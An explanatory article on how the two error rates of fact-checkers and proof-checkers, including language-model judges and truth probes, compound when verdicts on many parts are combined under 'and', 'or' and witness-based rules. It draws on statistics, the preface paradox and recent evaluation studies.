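# How verification error compounds when claims are joined by "and" or "or"

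## Checkers, their two kinds of error, and the logical shape of claims

A long text such as a biography or a mathematical proof contains many assertions, and few readers can judge all of them at once. People often split the text into parts, judge each part, and combine the verdicts into one. The judge may be a person, a language model (a system that generates text, such as ChatGPT) or other software, and all of these sometimes make mistakes. Combining the verdicts also combines the mistakes, in ways that elementary probability theory can predict.

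A short biography of a chemist might state 20 facts, such as her place and year of birth, degrees, employers and prizes. Twenty is a realistic number. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scores biographies written by language models on a scale set at 20 claims, the median count in an earlier pool of such texts. If a checker that gets most single facts right goes through all 20, its accuracy on single facts is not enough to determine how far a reader should trust its verdict on the whole biography. That also depends on which way the checker tends to err, how likely the facts were to be true in the first place, and whether "and" or "or" joins them.

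### Two error rates instead of one accuracy

A checker is anything that gives a true-or-false verdict on a claim and is sometimes wrong. Its false-rejection rate, r, is the probability that it judges a true claim false, and its false-acceptance rate, a, is the probability that it judges a false claim true. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the complements of these rates, sensitivity (1 − r) and specificity (1 − a), to describe language models that grade answers.

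The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous here because their meaning depends on which outcome counts as positive. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) treats finding an error as the positive outcome, so accepting an invalid proof is a false negative. In Lee and colleagues' set-up, the same mistake would be a false positive. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* by using the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection".

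The worked examples from here on use a checker with r = 0.05 and a = 0.10, and a claim with 20 parts. On average, this checker passes 95 of every 100 true parts and rejects 90 of every 100 false ones. These values were chosen for convenience, and real checkers can have much higher rates of either error.

Accuracy blends the two rates in proportions that have nothing to do with the checker. If a share π of the claims is true, then

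accuracy = π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − a).

For the running example, this gives 0.945 when 90% of the claims are true and 0.905 when 10% are, even though the checker is the same. Accuracy can also hide a checker's failure to catch most false claims. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which puts r below 0.04 and a above 0.75. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with r = 0.04 and a = 0.75 would be about 91% accurate, while a judge that accepted everything would be 92.5% accurate.

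Choosing a checker by accuracy may even mean choosing the wrong one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses; Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because most of the responses are harmless. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two success rates, by 0.81 to 0.75. In terms of the error rates, balanced accuracy equals 1 − (r + a)/2. It does not change with the mix of true and false cases, which is why Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing judges. But it is still too coarse for compound claims. A checker with r = 0.10 and a = 0.05 has the same balanced accuracy as the running example, 0.925, but it rejects wholly true 20-part claims far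 more often.

Lowering one of the two error rates also tends to raise the other. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this in language models that were checking solutions to mathematics problems step by step. They recorded the model's internal state just before it correctly rejected a bad step and just before it wrongly accepted one, and used the average difference as a direction of "strictness". Adding that direction to the model's state made it catch more errors but also reject more sound solutions. A direction built for leniency had the opposite effects. They partly avoided this trade-off by predicting whether each solution was sound and steering the model accordingly.

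### From a verdict to a probability

The error rates r and a each give the probability of a verdict, given whether the claim is true. A reader who knows the verdict and wants the probability that the claim is true also needs the prior, which is the claim's probability of being true before anyone checked it.

*Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors* (Schreiber and Amsterdamer, 2026), a study of databases that contain wrong entries, gives an example in which a source is right only 10% of the time and a verification tool's labels are wrong 20% of the time. The probability that an entry from this source is correct and is labeled "correct" is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that it is wrong but is labeled "correct" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The tool therefore labels 26% of entries "correct", and only 0.08/0.26, or about 31%, of those are correct. Even though the tool is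 right 80% of the time, an entry it labels "correct" is still more likely to be wrong than right.

Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in general form. With prior π,

P(true | accepted) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)a]

P(true | rejected) = πr / [πr + (1 − π)(1 − a)].

Working with odds, the probability of truth divided by the probability of falsehood, is often quicker. An acceptance multiplies the odds by (1 − r)/a, which is 9.5 in the running example. A rejection multiplies them by r/(1 − a), which is 1/18. For a single claim, this gives the following results.

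| Prior | Probability of truth after acceptance | Probability of truth after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.006 |

The top right-hand cell matters for mostly accurate texts, because when a checker rejects a claim that was 99% likely to be true before the check, the checker has most likely made a mistake.

Published evaluations do not always make clear whether they report the probability that a verdict is correct or the probability that a true or false claim is judged correctly. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, a program that extracts claims from a text and compares each with web search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, VeriScore matched them on 84% of the claims. Its verdict was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.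 These two percentages are probabilities that a verdict is correct, so they are not 1 − r and 1 − a. Converting them to error rates requires the share of claims that VeriScore accepts; if that were one half, r would be about 0.27 and a about 0.04. A high false-rejection rate would not be surprising, since VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one whenever the search finds no support for it.

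### Four forms of claim, and their negations

A conjunction is true only if all its parts, the conjuncts, are true. The chemist's biography is a conjunction, so one wrong date makes the whole biography false. This means that almost none of a set of texts may be entirely correct, even if most of the claims in them are. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded solutions to olympiad problems step by step. More than half of the steps by Claude Sonnet 4 were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

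A disjunction is true if at least one of its parts, the disjuncts, is true: "She won the prize in 1962 or in 1963."

An existential claim is true if at least one case of some kind exists, so over a finite list of cases it amounts to a long "or". Schreiber and Amsterdamer describe a database with ten entries, each naming a different company that a certain person founded. The claim that this person is a company founder is true if any one of the entries is correct. A universal claim is true if something holds for every case, so it amounts to a long "and". For example, "All her papers passed peer review" means that the first paper passed, and the second, and so on to the last. Some universal claims, such as those about all whole numbers, cover an endless list. They have the same logic, but nobody can check all their cases one by one.

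De Morgan's laws, named after the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan, connect these forms through negation:

not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

not (A or B) = (not A) and (not B).

Denying that all 20 facts in the biography are true means claiming that at least one is false. Denying that any of ten companies was hers means claiming that each of the ten was not. Likewise, negating a universal claim gives an existential one, and vice versa.

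Negation also exchanges the two errors. Reversing each verdict of a checker for a claim gives a checker for the claim's negation. If the claim is true and the original checker falsely rejects it, the reversed verdict falsely accepts the negation. The checker for the negation therefore has a false-acceptance rate of r and a false-rejection rate of a, which are 0.05 and 0.10 in the running example. Collot and colleagues note the equivalent fact that sensitivity and specificity trade places when the two labels do. As a result, every formula for "and" has a counterpart for "or", obtained by exchanging r with a and acceptance with rejection.

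### Combining the verdicts

The AND rule accepts the whole claim only if every part passes its check, and the OR rule accepts it if at least one part passes. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, write the AND rule as V ← v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ … ∧ vₚ, where each v is the verdict on one part, V is the verdict on the whole and ∧ stands for "and". The AND rule suits conjunctions and universal claims, and the OR rule suits disjunctions and existential ones. Both rules depend on the parts together meaning what the original claim meant. Zheng and Lee show how this can fail with an example in which a language model was given a sentence about the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo and his team losing all their international matches, and extracted the additional part that Ronaldo has a team.

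Calculating with these rules requires an assumption about how the checker's mistakes on different parts are related. The simplest is that they are independent given the truth. This means that, for any fixed set of true and false parts, a mistake on one part doesn't change the probability of a mistake on another. Schreiber and Amsterdamer make the same assumption when they calculate the probability of a whole set of labels. Under this assumption, probabilities can be multiplied. Given one true part and one false part, the running checker judges both correctly with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and both wrongly with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. It passes 20 true parts in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

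Independence is a starting assumption about the checker's mistakes, not about the facts. If the biographer confused the chemist with her sister, many of the 20 facts will be false together, but the checker's errors may still be independent given which facts are false. A checker that relies on one faulty encyclopedia, however, will make the same mistake on several parts at once. Multiplication then gives the wrong answer, and the assumption has to be dropped.

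### Where the procedure is in use

Automated fact-checking is the most familiar case. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split model-written biographies into short statements with one piece of information each, on average 26 to 41 per biography depending on the model, and compared them with Wikipedia. According to Amatya and colleagues, SAFE later extended the method beyond biographies, and VeriScore restricted it to verifiable claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues report the share of statements that Wikipedia supports and deliberately avoid the AND rule, which would give a biography with a few mistakes the same zero as one with many.

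The checker's errors still affect a share. Lee and colleagues show that if the true share is θ, the expected share of acceptances is (1 − r)θ + a(1 − θ). With the running example's rates, a text that is 90% true scores 86.5% on average, and one that is 30% true scores 35.5%.

Other fact-checkers do give a verdict on the whole claim. *DecomposeRL* (2026) has a language model call a claim supported if the evidence confirms every part and refuted if it contradicts any part, with a third verdict for insufficient evidence. *TRUST Agents* (2026) works with full logical formulas, in which a conjunction holds if all its parts do, a disjunction holds if at least one part does, and negation reverses a verdict. If the program cannot parse the formula, it takes a majority vote among the parts instead.

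The AND rule is the natural standard in proof checking, since one bad step can invalidate a proof. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions with 1,860 steps and counted a solution as correct only if every step was; *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applies the same standard to the same collection. When Pandit and colleagues tested language models as checkers, the weaker ones marked nearly every step correct, so r approached 0 and a approached 1. On research-level proofs, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* found both kinds of error in checkers built on GPT-5.4, which accepted invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. The stricter checker it proposes passed 8 of 11 valid proofs. It rejected one of the others because it took a stated condition literally, whereas the human expert had relied on an unstated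 convention.

A truth probe is a different kind of checker. It is a classifier that judges whether a statement is true from a language model's internal states, without asking the model for an answer. As the model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record these for many statements known to be true or false, and fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. The probe in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) subtracts the average activations, takes the weighted sum of what remains, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. A cut-off turns that number into a verdict.

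Marks and Tegmark's early study, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), included simple statements about cities and other topics, negated versions of them, 1,500 statements that join two claims about cities with "and", and 1,500 that join them with "or". Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and found that, in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, these probes ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards. The fault disappeared in the middle layers. Negation therefore swaps r and a when someone reverses the verdict on the original statement, but not necessarily when the checker judges the negated sentence afresh. On the same model, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements carried over to both conjunctions and disjunctions, but noticeably better to conjunctions on three of its topics.

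## Checking a conjunction part by part

If the checker's errors are independent, a true claim with n parts passes the AND rule with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. In the running example this is 0.36, so the checker rejects a flawless biography 64% of the time, even though it rejects a single true fact only 5% of the time.

A biography with k false facts passes only if the checker wrongly accepts all k of them and correctly accepts the other n − k:

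P(pass | k false parts) = aᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With one false fact among 20, this is 0.10 × 0.95¹⁹, or 0.038. With two, it is 0.004, because each additional false fact multiplies the probability by a/(1 − r), about 0.105 here.

| Number of parts | Probability that a wholly true claim passes | Probability that a claim with one false part passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.063 |
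| 20 | 0.36 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |

Longer conjunctions are more likely to be falsely rejected, but not more likely to be falsely accepted. A false conjunction has at least one false part, and it passes only if that part passes, which happens with probability at most a. Checking the other parts can only lower this probability. The bound does not require the checker's errors to be independent. If some false parts are harder to catch than others, the bound for the whole claim is the highest false-acceptance rate among them. The worst case is a single false part joined to true parts that the checker always passes.

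However, some of the protection against false claims comes from the checker's mistakes. When one of a biography's 20 facts is false, the checker in the running example misses it but rejects the biography anyway about 6% of the time, because it wrongly rejects a true fact. The overall verdict is then correct, but an editor who relied on the checker to find the error would change the wrong sentence.

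For a true 20-part claim to pass 95% of the time, r would have to be about 0.0026, roughly a twentieth of its value in the running example. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) traces claims in machine-written text back to source documents and includes a guard against false rejection. It counts a claim as fully supported only if the source strongly implies every part. After an unfavourable verdict, it widens its search to include the sources of passages that had yielded no evidence, in case it missed something there. It normally rejects the claim only after a set number of unfavourable verdicts in a row.

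Zheng and Lee's results are consistent with the pattern of accumulating rejections but don't establish it. They tested a small fact-checking model, MiniCheck-7B, on claims that require two, three or four linked pieces of evidence. When the model checked the parts separately, its score fell from 78 to 62 to 53 out of 100. Its score also fell when it checked each claim whole, from 83 to 72 to 67, so the claims that required more evidence were harder either way. The scores don't separate the two kinds of error, and faulty splitting could also have contributed.

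### The same rule in statistics

Statisticians call the AND rule an intersection-union test. Berger's 1980 report, *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, introduces it with the example of a buyer of upholstery fabric. The fabric is acceptable only if it meets nine standards, including a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds and surface wear of at least 15,000 cycles. The buyer tests each property at level α, so a property below its standard passes with probability at most α. The buyer accepts the fabric only if all nine properties pass.

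The chance of accepting a substandard fabric is then also at most α. People who run several tests normally have to make each one stricter, for example by dividing α by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). The AND rule needs no such correction because a substandard fabric has to pass the test that it ought to fail. Berger's proof also does not assume independence. That matters for the fabric because some of the nine measurements are counts and others are continuous, some are probably correlated, and a realistic joint model of them would be very hard to write down.

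Berger also shows that, under mild conditions, α is the lowest limit that can be guaranteed for this risk, because the risk gets arbitrarily close to α when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent. Using a 1952 result by the statistician Erich Lehmann, he shows that under stricter conditions the AND rule is the most powerful non-randomised test in which a better measurement never turns an acceptance into a rejection. This means that no other test of that kind with the same α would accept good fabric more often.

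Even the most powerful test can have little power. Power is the probability of accepting something good, so it corresponds to 1 − r. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discusses this loss of power in its October 2022 guidance on clinical trials with several endpoints, the outcomes by which a trial judges a drug. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each effect and the two outcomes are independent, its chance of detecting both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. To restore an 80% chance overall, the trial needs about a 90% chance on each, which requires more patients. The FDA advises careful thought before requiring success on more than two endpoints. With 20 independent endpoints, each at 80% power, an effective drug would succeed about 1% of the time.

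Some people have proposed compensating for the lost power by loosening each test, say from α = 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07. The FDA calls this "not acceptable" because it may undermine the interpretation of the drug's effect on each aspect of the disease. It also raises the whole trial's false-acceptance rate to the loosened level in Berger's worst case, where the drug works very well on one endpoint and not at all on the other. Similarly, a more lenient checker passes more true biographies but is also more likely to pass one with a single false fact.

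Equivalence testing also uses the rule. To show that two drugs are practically the same, a company must show that the difference between them is not too large in either direction, so the claim is a conjunction of two parts. The approval of most generic drugs depends on this kind of test. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) uses intersection-union tests to simplify and unify the methods for it.

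### Doubt that remains after every part has passed

Even if a false claim never passes with probability above a, the probability that an accepted text is false also depends on how likely it was to be true before checking. Long claims start out much less likely to be true than short ones, so the common fear that long texts contain undetected errors can still be justified.

Suppose that each fact has a 0.9 probability of being true before the check, independently of the others. If the running checker accepts a fact, this rises to 0.988. If all 20 facts pass, the probability that they are all true is 0.988²⁰, or 0.79 (using the unrounded figure), compared with 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, before the check. If 100 facts all pass, the probability that they are all true is only 0.31.

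In the 100-fact case, this remaining doubt far exceeds the false-acceptance rate. Almost every biography of that length contains several errors, and the checker accepts a flawed one only about once in three million attempts. Yet 69% of the biographies it accepts are flawed, because only about 27 biographies in a million are flawless and the checker rarely accepts those either.

Doubt grows with length because a longer biography has more places where a false fact could be. If every fact passes the check, the odds that all are true, rather than that only the birthplace is false, rise by a factor of (1 − r)/a, or 9.5. This factor doesn't depend on the number of facts, because the verdicts on the other facts are equally likely in both cases. Before the check, "exactly one fact is false" is 20/9, or about 2.2, times as probable as "all are true" in a 20-fact biography, and 11 times as probable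 in a 100-fact one. If every fact passes, these ratios are divided by 9.5, falling to 0.23 and 1.2.

Reducing false rejections would do little to make an accepted biography more reliable. If the false-rejection rate r fell to zero, a true 20-fact biography would always pass, but the probability that an accepted one is wholly true would rise only from 0.79 to 0.80. To raise it to 0.95, the false-acceptance rate a would have to fall from 0.10 to about 0.022. A more careful biographer, with a prior of 0.98 per fact, would have much the same effect, raising the probability to 0.96 with the original checker.

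These figures assume that one false fact does not make another more likely. If the biographer either had good sources and got every fact right, or confused the chemist with her sister and got every fact wrong, each pass would be evidence for every fact, and 20 passes would leave almost no doubt that all of them were true.

### Limits that hold without independence

Even when nobody knows how the parts are related, we can put upper and lower bounds on the combined probability. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. A true claim therefore fails the AND rule with probability at most nr. With r = 0.01 and 20 parts, this bound is 0.20, close to the 0.18 that independence would give. With r = 0.05 and 20 parts, the bound is 1, so it is uninformative.

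The Boole–Fréchet limits add an upper limit. If the parts have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all parts) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The probability of passing equals the lower limit when no two failures occur together. If the checker rejects each of 20 true facts 5% of the time, and always on different occasions, it rejects one fact on every occasion and the biography never passes. If the failures all coincide, the biography passes 95% of the time, which is the upper limit. The gap between the limits widens as parts are added. For parts with probability 0.95, it is 0.05 with two parts and 0.95 with 20. *Degradation in Probability Logic* examines a similar widening in other patterns of inference with three or more premises.

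The same limits apply to the truth of the parts. If each of the 20 accepted facts has a probability of 0.988, given all the verdicts, then the probability that they are all true lies between 0.77 and 0.988. Independence would give 0.79, which is near the bottom of that range, so dependence among the facts could raise the probability substantially here but lower it only slightly. For 100 facts, the range is 0 to 0.988, so the limits alone give no assurance that all the facts are true.

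In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) derives the exact loss from joining two statements with "and". The improbability of "x and y" equals the improbability of x plus that of y, minus the probability that both are false, so it is never more than their sum. He calls conjunction a "lossy" rule and compares it to compressing a digital image. Each use may lose something, but the maximum loss can be calculated, and the result is tolerable if the original is sharp and is compressed only a few times. He traces the bound to George Boole in 1854 and its version for conditional probabilities to Ernest Adams in 1966.

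Adams's theorem extends the bound from conjunctions to everything that follows from them. A statement's uncertainty is the probability that it is false, and the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This is because a false conclusion requires at least one false premise, and the union bound limits the probability of that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966. If a reader works out the chemist's age at her doctorate from two accepted dates, each with an uncertainty of 0.0116, the result has an uncertainty of at most about 0.023.

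*On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) examines when the worst case can occur. If an argument needs all its premises, and they can all be true together, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or makes the conclusion certainly false if that sum exceeds 1. If each premise has uncertainty ε, such an argument therefore no longer guarantees any minimum probability for its conclusion at about 1/ε premises, which is about 86 for the accepted facts. Arguments with redundant premises can have more premises before losing this guarantee, because their conclusions still follow without some of them.

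### The preface paradox

It can thus be reasonable to accept every part of a long text and still doubt the whole. Makinson (1965) presents this as a philosophical puzzle in *The Paradox of the Preface*. An author believes each statement in a new book. Because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, the author also believes that this one contains a mistake somewhere, and says so in the preface. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Makinson quotes a real preface of this kind from a 1952 mathematics textbook by R. L. Wilder.

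The same case arises in the running example if a book makes 300 statements and the checker accepts them all. Under the earlier assumptions, each statement is true with probability 0.988, and at least one is false with probability 0.97. Anyone who accepts every claim that is at least 95% probable must then accept all 300 statements and also accept that at least one of them is false.

Makinson himself replied in 1965 by separating the rationality of each belief from the rationality of the set. The example shows only that each belief is rational. He tentatively concluded that the whole set is not rational, and that an author who wants a rational set must change some of those beliefs.

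The philosopher Henry Kyburg had already drawn a different lesson from a lottery with a million tickets and one prize. It is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that all of them will. Kyburg concluded that accepting two statements does not commit anyone to accepting their conjunction, and he called the insistence on conjoining beliefs "conjunctivitis". One could avoid this conclusion by accepting only what is certain, but Kyburg objected that people would then have almost no beliefs about the world.

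Other philosophers want to keep the principle that Kyburg gave up. In *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, Martin Smith (2022) states it as the principle that anyone who has justification for believing each of several propositions has justification for believing their conjunction. He holds that the lottery and preface paradoxes challenge this principle, but that familiar strategies for defending it remain available. Any such defence has to deny that acceptance depends only on reaching a fixed level of probability short of certainty, since the 300 statements show that each part can be highly probable when the whole is not.

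Makinson is more tolerant of inconsistency in his 2012 paper than in his first one. The author could delete the admission from the preface, but that would ignore experience. Deleting enough statements to be safe would leave a very thin book. He thinks the best course is to recheck everything for as long as the effort is bearable. After that, the author may keep the inconsistent beliefs, provided there are many of them and the author conjoins them sparingly.

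For someone who combines verdicts, Kyburg's reply fits the arithmetic best. Each statement can have a 0.988 probability of being true while the probability of an error somewhere among them is 0.97. A contradiction appears only when a threshold turns these probabilities into plain acceptances, as happens whenever software stores an accepted fact as simply "true". Makinson describes this practice, which has appealed to some computer scientists, as "quick and dirty". Once a statement passes the threshold, the system treats it as certain. If the system later draws a conclusion from 100 stored facts, it no longer has the probabilities needed to judge how weak that conclusion may be.

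### Allowing one part to fail

Since the AND rule rejects most true 20-part claims, an obvious remedy is to forgive one failure. A wholly true biography then passes if the checker rejects none of its facts or exactly one:

0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.36 + 0.38 = 0.74.

The pass rate for fully true biographies doubles. But a biography with one false fact also passes more often, because the checker can now catch the error and still accept the text. The probability that it catches the error and accepts all 19 true facts is 0.90 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.34. The biography also passes if the checker misses the false fact and rejects at most one of the true ones, which adds 0.075. The total is 0.42, compared with 0.038 under the strict rule.

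| Failures allowed | All 20 parts true | One part false | Two parts false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

The entries are probabilities of acceptance. Under the strict rule, acceptance is 9.5 times as likely when all the facts are true as when one is false. The ratio drops to 1.8 if one failure is allowed and to 1.2 if two are, so acceptance is then almost as likely in either case. With the earlier prior of 0.9 per fact, the probability that an accepted biography is wholly true falls from 0.79 under the strict rule to 0.39 with one failure allowed. The false acceptance rate is also no longer guaranteed to stay below a.

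Allowing some failures works better when a text has many errors. Even with one failure allowed, the checker accepts a biography with three false facts only about 1% of the time. That may be enough for a reader who cares whether the text is broadly reliable, but it isn't enough for a proof, which one bad step can invalidate.

Another option is to keep the strict rule and draw a weaker conclusion from it. After 20 passes out of 20, the statement "all the facts are true" has a probability of 0.79, but "at most one is false" has a probability of 0.98. Adams and Levine's work on redundancy gives a bound for such statements that needs no independence. If each of n statements has uncertainty ε, the conclusion that more than m of them are true has an uncertainty of at most

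ε / (1 − m/n).

For "more than 18 of 20", the bound is 10ε, half the bound for "all 20", because the conclusion is false only when at least two statements are false. With ε = 0.0116, the bound falls from 0.23 to 0.12. In their own example, 1,000 people say in a telephone survey that they are Democrats, and each answer has an uncertainty of 0.02. The conclusion that all 1,000 are Democrats has no guarantee, but the conclusion that more than 900 are has an uncertainty of at most 0.2, however the errors are related.

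However, a weaker conclusion does not help true biographies pass the check. The strict rule still rejects 64% of them, so someone has to recheck the parts that failed.

### Averages and minimums of scores

Many automated checkers give each part a score between 0 and 1, then combine the scores into one verdict. Comparing the lowest score with a cut-off is equivalent to the AND rule, since the lowest score clears the cut-off only if all of them do. One mistaken low score is therefore also enough to reject a true claim. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, decided against the minimum because it can be sensitive to the checker's errors. They used the harmonic mean instead, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5.

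If 19 facts score 0.95 and one false fact scores 0.05, the minimum is 0.05, which clearly rejects the text at a cut-off of 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.905, which clearly accepts it, and would fall to 0.5 only if ten of the facts were false. The harmonic mean is 20/(19/0.95 + 1/0.05) = 20/40, exactly 0.5. It gives low scores far more weight than the average does, but a low score doesn't always cause rejection, and the weight of any one score shrinks as the text gets longer. If all the other facts score 0.95, the remaining fact must score above 0.34 for a two-fact text to pass, but only just above 0.05 for a 20-fact text, so a cut-off that is strict for short texts is lenient for long ones.

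An average is a sensible measure of how much of a text is true, which is how Min, Krishna and colleagues use the share of supported facts, but it does not show whether all of the text is true. If the scores are probabilities and all 20 facts score 0.9, then the average, the harmonic mean and the minimum are all 0.9, and they would still be 0.9 with 100 facts. The minimum is the upper Boole–Fréchet limit, the highest probability that the whole claim could have, so it is not a cautious estimate. If the facts are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is the product of their scores, about 0.12.

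When the probabilities of the facts are multiplied, it is again hard for a long text to pass. Twenty facts at 0.95 each give 0.36, which is below a cut-off of 0.5. A true biography has the same pass rate under the AND rule, but here 0.36 is the probability that the whole biography is true, so rejecting it would be justified.

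## Disjunctions, existential claims and the value of a witness

The OR rule rarely rejects a true claim but easily accepts a false one. Suppose someone claims that at least one of the chemist's 20 patents led to a commercial product. If none did, the checker reaches the right overall verdict only by rejecting all 20. With independent errors, it accepts the false claim with probability

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ,

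which is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88, in the running example. If exactly one patent led to a product, the checker rejects the claim only if it misses that patent and correctly rejects the other 19. The probability of this is

r(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05 × 0.9¹⁹ = 0.007.

With k true parts, the probability of a false rejection is rᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. By De Morgan's laws, these are the AND rule's formulas with r and a exchanged.

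| Number of parts | Probability that a wholly false claim passes | Probability that the checker rejects a claim with one true part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.0003 |

An acceptance under the OR rule is therefore weak evidence. With 20 parts, it is only 1.13 times as likely when one part is true as when none is. A rejection is much stronger evidence, since it divides the odds that one part is true rather than none by 18, the same factor as for a single claim.

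A checker may be right to accept an "or" claim but rely on the wrong part of it. When one of the 20 patents did lead to a product, the checker wrongly passes at least one of the other 19 about 86% of the time. A reader who picks one of the passed patents at random gets the right one only 42% of the time. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether such a patent exists, but it would mislead a historian who wants to know which one it was.

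### What a witness changes

A witness is a specific case offered to show that an existential claim or a disjunction is true, such as "patent 7 led to a product". The checker then has one claim to judge instead of 20. If no patent led to a product, the checker accepts the witness with probability 0.10 however many patents are on the list, compared with 0.88 for 20 patents under the OR rule.

In return, the false rejection rate rises from less than 1% under the OR rule to 5%, the rate at which the checker rejects a true witness. In an example from Iyengar (2026), *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a language model rated proposed fixes for real software problems. With one attempt per problem, discarding every fix rated below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt. Rejecting a witness also doesn't refute the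 disjunction, since another patent may qualify.

In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short witness that a computer can check quickly. One example is "Does 8,051 have a divisor other than 1 and itself?" Finding a divisor may take many attempts, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the witness's length and the checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The definition doesn't limit how long it may take to find the witness.

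The checker in this definition never makes a mistake. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, also considers checkers that toss coins and sometimes err, and requires the proposer to fix the certificate before the tosses. Lu shows why the order matters with an example of a checker that accepts false answers on only one very rare sequence of tosses. This checker is highly reliable, but if a claim counted as proved whenever some sequence would lead to acceptance, every claim would count as proved.

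### Searching for a witness that passes

The false-acceptance rate of 0.10 holds only if the choice of witness does not depend on the checker's mistakes. A proposer who can run the checker privately can try all 20 patents and put forward one that passes. Even if none of them led to a product, the proposer will find one that passes with probability 0.88. When the checker repeats its verdict in public, the reader sees only the patent that passed. With 44 false candidates, the search succeeds 99% of the time, and it can be faster if the proposer can perfect the components of a witness one at a time.

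The proposer need not be dishonest. A historian who reads through the patents until one seems convincing is doing the same search. Both searches favour candidates that the checker gets wrong.

Dependence between the errors can make a false acceptance more likely. In another of Lu's examples, an evaluator secretly picks one of N tasks as a test and uses it for every candidate program. There are N programs, and each can do only one task, different from the others'. Any given program passes with probability 1/N, but a proposer who submits them all is certain to get one through. If the evaluator instead picked a test independently for each program, the probability would be 0.64 for N = 20. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because every rejection rules out one of the tasks.

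A second checker can restore most of the protection. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, and the proposer may send it only one candidate that passed the first check. If no patent led to a product, the probability that a candidate passes both checks is 0.88 × 0.10 = 0.088. If the proposer may instead send every candidate that passed the first check, each patent has a 0.01 probability of passing both, and the probability that at least one does rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18.

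| Procedure for 20 patents | Acceptance if none qualifies | Acceptance if one qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| OR rule | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Witness named without a search (the right one, if there is one) | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Search, then one submission to a second checker | 0.088 | 0.45 |
| Search, then every pass to a second checker | 0.18 | 0.92 |

The third procedure rejects many true claims because the proposer picks at random among the patents that passed and often submits the wrong one. Submitting every patent that passed avoids most of these rejections but doubles the false acceptances. Under both procedures, acceptance is about five times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so it is about equally strong evidence for the claim.

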